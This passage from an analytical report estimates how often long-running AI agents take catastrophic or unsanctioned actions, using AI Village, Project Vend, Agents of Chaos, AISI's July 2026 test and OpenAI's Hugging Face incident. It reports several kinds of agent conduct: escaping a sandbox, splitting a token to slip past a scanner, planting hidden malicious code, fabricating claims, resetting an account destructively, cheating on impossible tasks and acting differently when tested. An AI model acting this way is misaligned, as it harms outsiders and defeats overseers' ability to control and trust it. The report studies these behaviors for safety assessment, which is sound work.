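As K grows, this approaches e/h, the share of all endings that are escapes, so the limit depends heavily on how likely the other endings are. In the table below, each attempt has a 1% chance of escape, a 5% chance of completing the task if the task is possible, and a 4% chance of stopping safely if the agent is willing to stop.

| Situation | Escaped by attempt 10 | By attempt 100 | With no limit | Most attempts that keep the risk at or below 15% |
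|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible task, agent willing to stop | 6.5% | 10% | 10% | no limit needed |
| Impossible task, agent willing to stop | 8.0% | 20% | 20% | 27 |
| Impossible task, agent never stops | 9.6% | 63% | 100% | 16 |

After ten attempts, the three situations are hard to tell apart. After a hundred attempts, the agent that never stops is about six times as likely to have escaped as the agent with a possible task. A short test would need very many runs to reveal the difference.

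The model also affects how to count exposure. Suppose a team allows 50 attempts in each of 1,000 runs, and the agents finish after six attempts on average. The exposure is 6,000 attempts, not 50,000, because an agent cannot escape after its run ends. With no escapes, the upper bound on the escape rate is 0.05% per attempt instead of 0.006%. Runs that use all 50 attempts add 50 each to the exposure, but they count as neither completed tasks nor safe stops, because nobody knows how they would have ended.

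### What an experiment has to log

Bouke checked whether published evidence contains the information that the model requires. The audit covered 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026, and none of the evaluations recorded everything needed to estimate the full process. Of the 102 evaluations:

- 87 recorded either an effect outside the agent's limits or a violation of the task's rules.
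- 26 treated safe stopping as an outcome in its own right, and 20 of those also recorded such an effect or violation.
- 23 distinguished at least partly between blocked and successful attempts.
- 79 did not separate running out of attempts from failing.
- 26 released at least some step-by-step records.

The incident reports rarely include the number of attempts that failed before one succeeded, so a reader cannot calculate either a or b. People write these reports because an attempt succeeded. In 20 of the 22, the agent had an effect outside its limits, and 19 involved open internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

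The exact counts in the audit are less certain than they look. One auditor did the main coding, and a second who rechecked 30 evaluations agreed only half the time about which unit an evaluation used. Bouke also designed the model that sets the requirements. The main conclusion is more reliable, because none of the evaluations with step-by-step records meets all the conditions, even if every unclear answer is resolved in the evaluations' favor.

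A team can avoid these gaps by deciding what to log before it starts. This list combines Bouke's proposed record with the inputs for this section's calculations.

| What to log | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The unit of exposure, and a numbered entry for each attempt | counting exposure and comparing early attempts with late ones |
| The limit on attempts, and whether the agent knew it | judging whether the result applies under another limit |
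| Whether the task was possible within the rules | separating ordinary tasks from those that invite rule-breaking |
| What the agent could access at each point | leaving out hours with no opportunity for the event |
| Every forbidden attempt, and whether the environment blocked it | estimating a and b separately |
| Every attempt to stop or ask for help, and whether the system allowed it | distinguishing an agent that would not stop from one that could not |
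| How the run ended, including interventions and exhausted limits | deciding how much exposure each run contributes |
| The model, instructions, memory, chats and tasks that runs have in common | grouping runs into clusters and choosing values of r |

The row about stopping comes from a real case in Bouke's audit. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task with a command that failed because of a configuration error, then tried to give up seven more times. In a log that recorded only outcomes, the agent would have appeared to keep going.

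With such a log, the laboratory can recalculate the bound from its clean week. Suppose the agents had write access to customer data for half of their hours, which leaves 8,400. They worked in ten groups of ten, each with a shared notebook, and the laboratory assumes r = 0.5 within groups and zero between them. The hundred agents then count as about 18 independent agents, which reduces the exposure to about 1,530 agent-hours. If the reviewers would notice 80% of events, it falls to about 1,220. The upper bound is one event per 410 hours with access. A fleet of 10,000 agents that also had access half the time could cause an event every five minutes on average, compared with every 34 minutes under the original bound.

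## What the agent experiments run so far can show

Most teams that run agents for weeks publish transcripts and anecdotes but no count of agent-hours. The AI Village is a partial exception, because readers can calculate the count from its published schedule. For other well-known experiments, readers can at best calculate an upper limit on agent-hours.

### Nine months of the AI Village

The research group AI Digest runs AI Village, in which each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google workspace, and all the agents share a group chat. The project's account of April to December 2025 covers 19 models from five companies and 16 goals, including raising money for charity, selling merchandise and finding readers for a blog. The project grew each quarter, from four agents running for two hours each weekday to ten agents running for four or five.

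| Period in 2025 | Weekdays | Agents | Hours a day | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 65 | 4 | 2 | 520 |
| July to September | 66 | 7 | 3 | 1,386 |
| October to December | 66 | 10 | 4 to 5 | 2,640 to 3,300 |
| Total | 197 | | | 4,546 to 5,206 |

The weekday counts make no deduction for holidays, which fits the statement in AI Village's FAQ that the project has run every weekday since April 1, 2025. The lower total may still be slightly too high. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents moved to four hours a day on October 22. If they ran for three hours a day until then, the lower total falls to about 4,400.

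Anyone who repeats this calculation from the project's website could miscount the agent-hours in two ways. The timeline lists a goal that had lasted 11 days as "44 agent hours", which seems to count four clock hours a day without multiplying by the number of agents. About ten agents were running, so the goal had taken roughly 440 agent-hours as this report defines them. The Village's day numbers also appear to include weekends, since one agent called December 31 "Day 274". Multiplying by 274 days instead of 197 would make the exposure about 40% too high.

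The team mentions no catastrophic action that harmed someone outside the project. If none occurred, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one such action per 1,500 to 1,700 agent-hours. At that rate, the customer's fleet of 10,000 agents in the earlier example would produce one about every ten minutes.

### Why the Village's bound is looser than it looks

That bound treats the agents as independent, but they read one another's messages all day. While the agents were organizing an event, OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. The other agents accepted the claim, and each lost more than eight hours as a result. With the pessimistic correlation of 0.5 suggested earlier for agents that share a chat, four agents count as 1.6 independent ones, seven as 1.75 and ten as 1.8. The exposure falls to between 1,030 and 1,150 agent-hours, and the upper bound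 rises to about one event per 350 to 390 agent-hours.

For a customer who wants to deploy one particular model, the bound is weaker still, because the total hours are spread over 19 models. An agent that took part from the first day to the last would have run for 590 to 660 hours, enough for a bound of about one event per 200 agent-hours. A model that joined at the start of December would have run for at most 115 hours, enough for a bound of one event per 38 agent-hours.

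The team also ran only one copy of each model, with a memory that carried over from day to day, so it cannot separate a model's tendencies from the history of that copy. During the merchandise competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and then expected the next misclick to be a bug too. The team asks whether a fresh copy would have developed the same habit. For a danger that builds up in memory, all of a model's hours count as one independent run.

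The agents also had little chance to do harm during many of the hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place, and GPT-5 and o3 spent weeks working on spreadsheets instead of their goals. Kozobarich reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped 80 minutes early when it was struggling, and that the team eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents.

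The agents' opportunity to cause some kinds of harm changed during the year. According to AI Village's post on the Hugging Face incident, the agents became skilled enough to contact people on their own only in the autumn of 2025, and that winter the team changed their prompts to stop unsolicited messages. Most of the useful evidence about harm from messaging strangers therefore comes from a few months at the end of the year. Even if all the agent-hours from October to December counted, the bound would be about one event per 900 to 1,100 agent-hours.

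The team may also have missed events, since it says it has more data than it can process. Binksmith announced in *How the AI Village works* that researchers can now get more than a year of the agents' records, so outsiders could search them for a defined event. That could tighten the bound without more running time, although the records might not show harm that happened elsewhere on the internet.

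### How long the Village would need

The Village now runs 27 agents for eight hours every weekday, or 216 agent-hours a day. At that rate, it matches its 2025 total in less than five weeks and would produce about 56,400 agent-hours in a full year. If no catastrophic action occurred in that year, the bound would be one per 19,000 agent-hours.

Ruling out rates above one per million agent-hours takes 3 million incident-free agent-hours. The 27 agents would need about 53 years to accumulate them on their present weekday schedule, or 38 years if they ran every day. The team also runs 11 agents in a side Village that is open to humans. Including them would shorten the 53 years to about 38, if they keep the same hours and their hours count equally. Running the main Village around the clock, which the team hopes to do eventually, would cut the time to less than 13 years.

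These times assume that the agents are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, 27 agents provide only as much evidence as fewer than two independent ones, so the 53 years become about 750. The Village's agents all use different models, which may make them less alike than copies of one model, but it also means that each model runs for only about 2,100 hours a year.

### A shop and a laboratory server

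In Project Vend, a collaboration between Anthropic and Andon Labs, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. It set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers, and for a time it told them to send payments to an account it had made up. In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase with newer models, more agents and shops in other cities.

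Anthropic's accounts do not include agent-hours. One agent running around the clock for 30 days would accumulate 720 agent-hours, so a month without a catastrophic action would give an upper bound of one such action per 240 agent-hours at best. The agent probably had less to do when the office was empty. An agent running a small shop can also waste its budget by selling snacks at a loss, but it has few ways to cause a disaster. The first phase therefore provides very little evidence about an agent with access to a company's main bank account.

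The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had much broader permissions. They could use the command line without restriction and rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to them and trying to make them fail. The paper describes eleven case studies and reports at least ten significant security breaches.

According to the paper, the six agents it names each ran around the clock. Over two weeks, that makes 2,016 agent-hours, so if none took a catastrophic action, the bound would be one such action per 670 agent-hours. But people prompted most of the agents' actions. An unprompted agent received an automatic check-in every 30 minutes by default and replied with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. An hour with only two such replies adds hardly any exposure. If the agents had done substantive work for two hours a day, the exposure would be 168 agent-hours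 and the bound one catastrophic action per 56 agent-hours.

It is also debatable whether the record is free of incidents. In the first case study, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it proposed resetting the whole account, asked the researcher to confirm, carried out the reset and lost access to its mail. This was only a nuisance because the mailbox was experimental and the password invented, but the same action could have been a catastrophe for a company that kept its only copy of some contracts in the mailbox. Counting the reset as one event would raise the most favorable bound from one per 670 agent-hours to one per 425.

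Ten breaches in 2,016 agent-hours is about one per 200 hours, but that isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for breaches. If forty researchers had joined in, they would probably have found more in the same number of agent-hours. The number of attempted attacks would be a better denominator, but the paper reports only some of the failed ones because it was meant to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often agents fail.

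### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Among these experiments, only AISI's July 2026 cybersecurity test has a published number of comparable runs. Agents took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 10 of those runs, or 8.2%, with an exact two-sided 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.6%.

That interval assumes the runs were independent, which they were not. According to AISI, one agent posted public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its own login details for this purpose. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong partly because an earlier one did. If this dependence halved the effective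 sample size, leaving the equivalent of five affected runs out of 61, the interval would widen to between 2.7% and 18.1%.

The ten runs also differ in severity. In the worst, the agent bundled hidden malicious code with a genuine bug fix and used a second account to vouch for its own work. In four other Mythos 5 runs, agents used public services to make locally hosted attack tools reachable from the internet. Both kinds of action went outside the limits of the test, but few people would want to count them together in a single number.

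The totals for the two main models are tempting to compare, since Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) objects that this is "a count, not a rate", because AISI's report does not establish that the two models faced matching conditions. The number of runs allows a somewhat better comparison:

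| Model | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |

If the two models had the same risk and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would have at least this large a share of the ten affected runs about 1.7% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence of a difference between the two sets of runs, but it doesn't show that the models caused it. AISI used two versions of the test environment, and a misconfigured prompt in some runs led agents to believe that they could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. If those runs were unevenly divided between the models, that could explain part of the gap, as could the accounts that earlier agents left behind.

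Nobody outside AISI can turn the result into an hourly rate, because the institute did not publish how long the runs lasted. The Hacker News reports that one agent spent 34 hours trying to get its malicious code accepted. If every run lasted that long, the rate would be one affected run per 415 agent-hours, compared with one per 37 if the average was three hours.

The experiment's conditions are the strongest reason not to apply the 8.2% figure elsewhere. OpenAI told Scientific American that these conditions, which included disabled misuse filters, "do not reflect ordinary use". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that people had asked these systems to hack and they had hacked. Both points are fair, but neither fully explains the attacks on bystanders, because some agents exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task as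 intended.

A follow-up study gives an idea of how much the rate depends on the situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the incident. Each agent started with a summary of failed attempts at its challenge. Mythos 5 went on to try to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of samples, and two of them never did.

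AISI describes one sustained attack of this kind among 43 Mythos 5 runs in the real test, or about 2%. The simulated rate is about 25 times as high, probably in large part because the scenarios begin after honest methods have failed. The low rates are also hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models often suspected a test of their alignment, and they cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its samples that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may not describe what it would do on the real internet.

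AISI's audit of its past evaluations had covered about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews reported on it. If the audit found no cases and missed none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one per 13,000 transcripts. But AISI says all its other evaluations already use fine-grained network controls, so in most of those transcripts the agents may have had no way to reach a stranger.

### The records side by side

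The bounds in this table assume that the hours and runs are independent and that no events were missed. The "most possible" hours assume that every agent ran around the clock.

| Experiment | Agents and duration | Agent-hours | Event and count | 95% bound or interval | Main reason to distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, April to December 2025 | 4 to 10 at a time, on weekdays | 4,500 to 5,200, from the schedule | Severe, hard-to-reverse harm to outsiders: none reported | At most one per 1,500 to 1,700 agent-hours | Shared chat, and 19 models pooled |
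| Project Vend, first phase | 1 for about a month | Not published; 720 most possible | The same: none reported | At best, one per 240 agent-hours | One agent in one small shop |
| *Agents of Chaos* | 6 for two weeks | Not published; 2,016 most possible | The same: none, if Ash's mailbox does not count | At best, one per 670 agent-hours | Agents mostly waiting for people |
| AISI, July 2026 | 7 models in 122 runs | Not published | Irreversible harm to outsiders: none found | At most 2.4% of runs | People stopped the worst attempts |
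| AISI, July 2026 | 7 models in 122 runs | Not published | Unsanctioned action against outsiders: 10 runs | 4.0% to 14.6% of runs | Later runs reused what earlier ones left |

None of the hourly bounds is below one event per 1,700 agent-hours. The first three experiments total at most 7,900 agent-hours, which gives a combined bound of about one event per 2,600. This bound is lower but no more useful, because it describes an average over a shopkeeping agent, several laboratory assistants and a group of fundraising agents, a mixture that no customer will deploy.

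For catastrophic actions, these experiments exclude only rates that would make an agent unusable. An agent that caused one catastrophe per 1,700 hours would cause about five a year if it ran around the clock, and a company would notice that without statistical analysis. The clean records are compatible with an agent that never causes a catastrophe, but also with one that causes a catastrophe by its third month of continuous operation.

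### The chance of seeing a behavior at least once

Long runs are much better at revealing common behaviors than at excluding rare ones. The chance of seeing a behavior at least once in T agent-hours is one minus the chance of a clean record:

1 − exp(−rate × T)

The table applies the formula to 5,000 agent-hours, about what the Village produced in 2025, and to a full year at its current size.

| True rate of the behavior | Chance of at least one case in 5,000 agent-hours | Chance in 56,400 agent-hours |
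|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 agent-hours | 99% | almost certain |
| 1 per 10,000 | 39% | 99.6% |
| 1 per 100,000 | 5% | 43% |
| 1 per million | 0.5% | 5% |

If an agent does something strange once every thousand hours, it almost certainly would have happened during nine months of the Village. With ten times the exposure, the larger Village should reveal in a year most behaviors that occur once per 10,000 hours, but it would still have little chance of showing one that occurs once per million hours.

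Dependence between hours lowers these chances and raises the bounds. If the 5,000 hours carry only as much information as 1,100 independent ones, the chance of seeing a behavior that occurs on average once per 1,000 hours falls from 99% to about 67%. Both percentages assume that someone notices the behavior when it occurs.

The second column is consistent with the many odd stories that come out of such projects, because a field experiment can reveal many kinds of behavior at once, including ones nobody has thought of. Suppose that agents have a hundred kinds of misbehavior, each occurring independently at a rate of one per 100,000 agent-hours. Any particular kind has a 5% chance of appearing in 5,000 hours, but on average about five of the hundred will appear, and the chance of seeing at least one is over 99%. Surprises are therefore normal even when each kind is rare, and the absence of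 one specific danger from a long list of surprises is weak evidence against it.

One such surprise came in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that it was trapped and published a plea for help. Counting this as one event in 5,000 agent-hours gives a 95% interval for the rate from one per 900 agent-hours to one per 200,000. Even that range is probably too narrow for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the 5,000 agent-hours are pooled across all the models and the plea followed two weeks of misclicks that had built up in one agent's memory.

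### What the Village's agents did

The Village team found several kinds of misbehavior common enough to show up in a few thousand hours. While working to reduce poverty and promote a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained fabricated claims, such as partnerships with charities that did not exist. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to nonexistent addresses.

Three hundred emails in the last quarter of 2025 would be about one for every ten agent-hours. That rate is misleading because the emails came from outreach for two goals, and an agent that had written a false claim once could copy it into the next message. For estimating how likely the next outreach project is to produce false claims, the sample is closer to two observations than 300. The nuisance to recipients is better measured by the dozens of emails that were delivered, though this number will get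 closer to the number attempted as agents get better at finding addresses.

Kozobarich traced how one of these false claims grew. The charity Heifer International sent the agents a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded it as evidence that their benefits checker was useful and routinely cited it in their outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

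Incidents like these led the team to search for deliberate deception. In 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, it found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a false web address or an action it had never taken. This is one case per 1,700 summaries, with a 95% interval from about one per 1,300 to one per 2,200. If the summaries cover the whole nine months, agents did this roughly once every 70 to 80 agent-hours.

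With 64 events, this is among the more precise measurements from a field experiment, but it counts only stated plans to fabricate. These must be a small part of all the false claims, since more than 150 of the 300 emails alone contained fabrications. The team also found self-serving falsehoods with no sign of intent in the agents' reasoning, and a summary can omit an intention that the full reasoning contained. The 64 cases are better read as a minimum for deliberate fabrication than as a measure of how often the agents said false things.

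The team found other problems when it looked into an apparent success. In a chess tournament between the agents, the only wins by checkmate came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves. During a goal about acts of kindness, agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails that some recipients regarded as spam. During another goal, the agents designed an experiment and recruited 39 people, and the team had to stop them from unintentionally misleading the participants about payment and ethical approval. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but each is a documented case of agents doing something they weren't told to do.

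The team describes the events in the Village as "existence proofs" and warns that other runs or environments could have produced entirely different outcomes. The record supports this modest claim. Existence proofs also have practical uses. After the outreach emails, the team told its agents not to send unsolicited messages to humans, a sensible step it could take without knowing how often they made false claims.

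### Whether the Village foreshadowed the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI published its August 26, 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, the AI Village team compared it with what they had seen in the Village and argued that many of the incident's surprises had been visible there for some time. Village agents had appointed themselves leaders, divided work among themselves, left notes for later agents and accepted questionable instructions from one another. The team says it therefore seems to have been much less surprised by the incident than most people.

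The post includes the caveat that "hindsight is 20/20" and that the team picked out observations to match events that had already happened. After more than a year of agents talking to one another, the team had so much material that it could probably have found precedents for many different incidents, including ones that never took place. Predictions published before July would have been much better evidence, particularly if the team had also listed what it did not expect.

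The post also reports differences between the Village's agents and OpenAI's. The team had not seen its agents abandon their assigned goals to benefit the group, as OpenAI's agents did, and it had not studied how agents behave under time pressure. The set-ups were also very different. The Village runs one copy each of 27 models, always with cybersecurity safeguards on and a help desk address in the prompt. The team describes OpenAI's system as about 1,200 copies of two models, sometimes without those safeguards and with no instructions for contacting the researchers.

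The largest mismatch concerns impossible tasks, which OpenAI had assigned to most or all of the agents involved. The Village team had also given its agents goals they could not achieve, such as reducing global poverty, but none of them had resorted to desperate measures. The team hypothesizes that this is because nobody rewards or selects Village agents for success. Before July, anyone relying on the Village's record would have wrongly expected OpenAI's agents to stay within their limits too.

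## Whether the bound holds for a new model or new tasks

OpenAI has published a far larger clean record than any of these experiments produced. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes five months of monitoring the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. A language model reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, which are full logs of agents' sessions, including their reasoning and commands. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity level and about 1,000 at the moderate level, many of which came from deliberate tests.

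If "tens of millions" means at least ten million, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million trajectories for events at the highest level. This assumes that the monitor would have caught every such event. The bound also excludes traffic that the monitor did not cover, mostly from custom or local set-ups. OpenAI put this at less than 0.1% of traffic, which could still be nearly 10,000 trajectories for every ten million.

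By the end of July, OpenAI had disclosed two sets of serious failures by its own agents.

### What followed the clean record

On July 20, OpenAI described the failures that had led it to pause internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. One occurred on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit their results publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer that should have kept it off the internet, and then submitted its work publicly.

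In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A security scanner detected an access token and blocked its first attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. Almost all the conditions differed from those of the March record.

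| | Coding record, to March | Long-horizon model | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Those that staff used for coding | A new model, more persistent than earlier ones | Mainly a research model from training runs that began in May and June; GPT-5.6 Sol also took part |
| Tasks | Internal coding | Long, open-ended problems, including evaluations | 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved |
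| Safeguards | Monitoring of nearly all traffic | Limited access, with monitoring | Reduced safeguards; the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run |
| What OpenAI reported | Alerts counted by severity | Examples of failures, without a total | One incident, described step by step |

The later events did not refute the March bound, because they came from models and tasks that had not contributed to it. It is also unclear which of them would have counted as events under the March definition. The bound would have misled only someone who applied it to these other agents. If the ExploitGym launch had 30,000 agents, as assumed earlier, a rate of 3 in 10 million would have predicted 0.009 attackers, but about 700 agents took part in the attack.

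Adding the attack to the coding record would not have corrected the mistake, because a large volume of safe coding can hide a high rate of dangerous behavior among a few unusual agents. Suppose OpenAI had monitored coding for another five months at the same pace and then counted the attack as one event in 20 million trajectories. The multiplier for one event is 4.74, so the upper bound would have fallen from 3 to 2.4 in 10 million.

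### When the tasks change

An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for different types of task. If a share w₁ of the tasks has rate r₁, a share w₂ has rate r₂, and so on, then:

overall rate = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

The overall rate can therefore rise even if the agent behaves exactly as before on each type of task.

ExploitGym gives a rough idea of how much the rates can differ. The 198 never-solved tasks were 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized message board. Bouke calculates from these figures that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one of the other 700. If the agents discussed 100 tasks, for example, these included 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks (47%) and seven of the other 700 (1%). The ratio is the same whatever the total.

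Suppose the same ratio applied to a dangerous event, so that its rate was r on solved tasks and 47r on never-solved ones. If 1% of an agent's tasks are of the never-solved type, the overall rate is 0.99r + 0.01 × 47r, or 1.46r. If that share rises to 50%, the overall rate is 24r, about 16 times as high. A customer could make this change without noticing, for example by giving its agents only the support tickets that its staff had failed to resolve.

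The laboratory in the earlier examples finished 2,000 tasks in its incident-free week, so its upper bound was one event per 670 tasks. The next table covers the case where 20 of those tasks (1%) were of the never-solved type.

| Share of never-solved tasks in the deployment | Rate compared with the laboratory's, if the ratio is 47 | 95% bound, if the ratio is 47 | 95% bound, if the ratio is unknown |
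|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | the same | one per 670 tasks | one per 670 tasks |
| 10% | 3.8 times | one per 170 | one per 67 |
| 22% | 7.6 times | one per 88 | one per 30 |
| 50% | 16 times | one per 41 | one per 13 |

The last column is for analysts who do not want to rely on the 47. In the worst case, all the danger lies in the type of task whose share has grown by the largest factor, and the bound rises by that factor. If the share grows from 1% to 50%, the bound is 50 times higher. If the deployment includes a type of task absent from the record, the record gives no bound for it.

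The 47 may be unreliable because it comes from a single incident in which agents influenced one another, and because discussing a task on a message board differs from attacking a company. The 198 tasks that were never solved also weren't necessarily impossible, since a better model might have solved some of them.

Bouke adds that the figure is a ratio per task, because OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts. Agents probably spent much longer on tasks they could not solve. If those tasks took ten times as long, the ratio per hour would be 4.7. Raising the share of unsolved tasks from 1% to 50% would then multiply the rate per hour by about 3.3 and the rate per task by 16.

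Tasks without an honest solution may still be more dangerous. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort. Bouke also cites ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one part of the benchmark, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a human instead. The rate of dangerous behavior may therefore depend as much on whether an agent has an acceptable way to stop as on how hard its tasks are.

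### When the safeguards or settings change

The same model's rate can also vary widely on the same tasks. After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. That rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request).

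With a factor this large, the attack is a poor guide to how often the same model would do such things inside ChatGPT. It also means that if a developer has established a bound of one event per million agent-hours with those protections, a customer who removes them might have to assume one per 10,000.

Changing a single setting can change how a model behaves. Bouke, reading from a chart in OpenAI's technical report, finds that almost no agents used the message board at the three lowest of seven levels of reasoning effort, but about 7% did at the highest. An incident-free record at low effort would therefore have been weak evidence about the same model at high effort.

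When an agent runs for weeks, its working memory can fill up, and its software then usually replaces the older part with a summary. Bouke cites a study, Missing Boundary, in which agents acted beyond their limits in 87% of runs when this summary left out the rules about what they could do. Runs too short to need a summary can't show this problem, however many finish without an incident.

### When the model changes

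Developers replace models so quickly that a customer who always wants the best one has little time to test it. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into an index of capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Ruling out rates above one event per million agent-hours takes 3 million incident-free agent-hours. To finish in seven weeks (1,176 hours), a customer would need about 2,550 agents running without pause, and by then the typical leading model would have lost its lead. Finishing in half the time, to leave a few weeks for using the model, would take about 5,100 agents. The much stricter target for Anthropic's internal platform, which required 788 million agent-hours, would take about 670,000 agents over the seven weeks.

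A customer that doesn't need the leading model could keep the same one for a year and accumulate the 3 million hours with about 340 agents, provided that the developer left the model unchanged.

Incident-free hours from older versions count in full only if the new version's incident rate is no higher than theirs. That is reasonable to assume if the developer has changed only the billing software, but hard to defend after new training. OpenAI reports that its previous models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, whereas its long-horizon model often kept trying. Millions of incident-free hours from the previous models would have been misleading evidence about this behavior in the new one.

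An older model may also have a clean record because it was not capable enough to cause harm. On the NanoGPT task, earlier models found no weakness in the sandbox and gave up on the public submission. The newsletter writer thezvi objects that a model's failure to find a way out is not reassuring if it was looking for one, because a more capable successor will probably succeed.

If an old model and a new one try to escape equally often, but the old one succeeds in one of every 1,000 attempts and the new one succeeds in half, the new model's escape rate is 500 times as high.

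An analyst who still wants to use the old hours can discount them. Suppose the new model's rate is at most k times the old model's. If the new rate is r, the old rate was at least r/k, so the chance that both records are clean is at most exp(−r × (T_new + T_old/k)). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

upper bound = 3/(T_new + T_old/k)

Each agent-hour with the old model then counts as 1/k of an agent-hour with the new one. The table shows the result for 3 million incident-free agent-hours with the old model and 30,000 with the new one.

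| Largest increase assumed (k) | Effective agent-hours | 95% upper bound for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no increase) | 3,030,000 | one per million agent-hours |
| 10 | 330,000 | one per 110,000 |
| 100 | 60,000 | one per 20,000 |
| No limit assumed | 30,000 | one per 10,000 |

The choice of k changes the bound by a factor of up to 100. An analyst cannot choose k from two clean records, but rates of common misbehavior offer some guidance. In the simulated scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 7.5 times as often as Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra did so more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. A k of ten therefore seems the minimum to assume after new training, but rare behavior could change by much more.

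Pooling probably affects OpenAI's coding record too. The record covers five months, about three times a model's median stay at the top, so it may well combine several models. If the newest model had produced 5% of ten million trajectories, the upper bound from its own trajectories would be 6 in a million, 20 times the bound for the whole record.

### When agents recognize a test

The calculations so far assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. If it behaves well only when it recognizes a test, more testing does not help.

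Suppose an analyst thinks that an agent has a 90% chance of being harmless. There is also a 5% chance that it takes one catastrophic action per 1,000 agent-hours everywhere, and a 5% chance that it does so only outside tests. A harmless agent is certain to have a clean test, and so is an agent that is dangerous only outside tests. An agent that is dangerous everywhere has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 hours. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a clean test, and rescaling so that the results add up to 100%, gives:

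| What the agent is like | Before the test | After 3,000 clean hours | After 3 million clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| Dangerous everywhere | 5% | 0.3% | practically 0% |
| Dangerous only outside tests | 5% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

The test nearly rules out the possibility that the agent is dangerous everywhere. But the odds that it is harmless, rather than dangerous only outside tests, remain 18 to one even after 3 million hours, because both kinds of agent were certain to pass. Singh (2026) makes the same general point in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* about an adversary that stays inactive until a system has passed its assessment.

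Recognizing the test some of the time weakens the bound but doesn't make it useless. If an agent recognizes the test during 90% of its hours and always behaves well then, only the other 10% count as exposure, and the bound is ten times as high. We can't infer that percentage from the incident-free record. This matters in practice because Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models often suspected they were being tested.

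Agents can also behave worse when they know they are being tested. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had read the published paper and code for ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check whether they had used the intended weakness to find the flag. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but many kept trying to exploit Hugging Face for days because they thought the flag alone would not earn a score. OpenAI says its version of the grader made no such check. The evaluation itself may therefore have caused some of the danger, and an agent doing ordinary office work might never have behaved this way.

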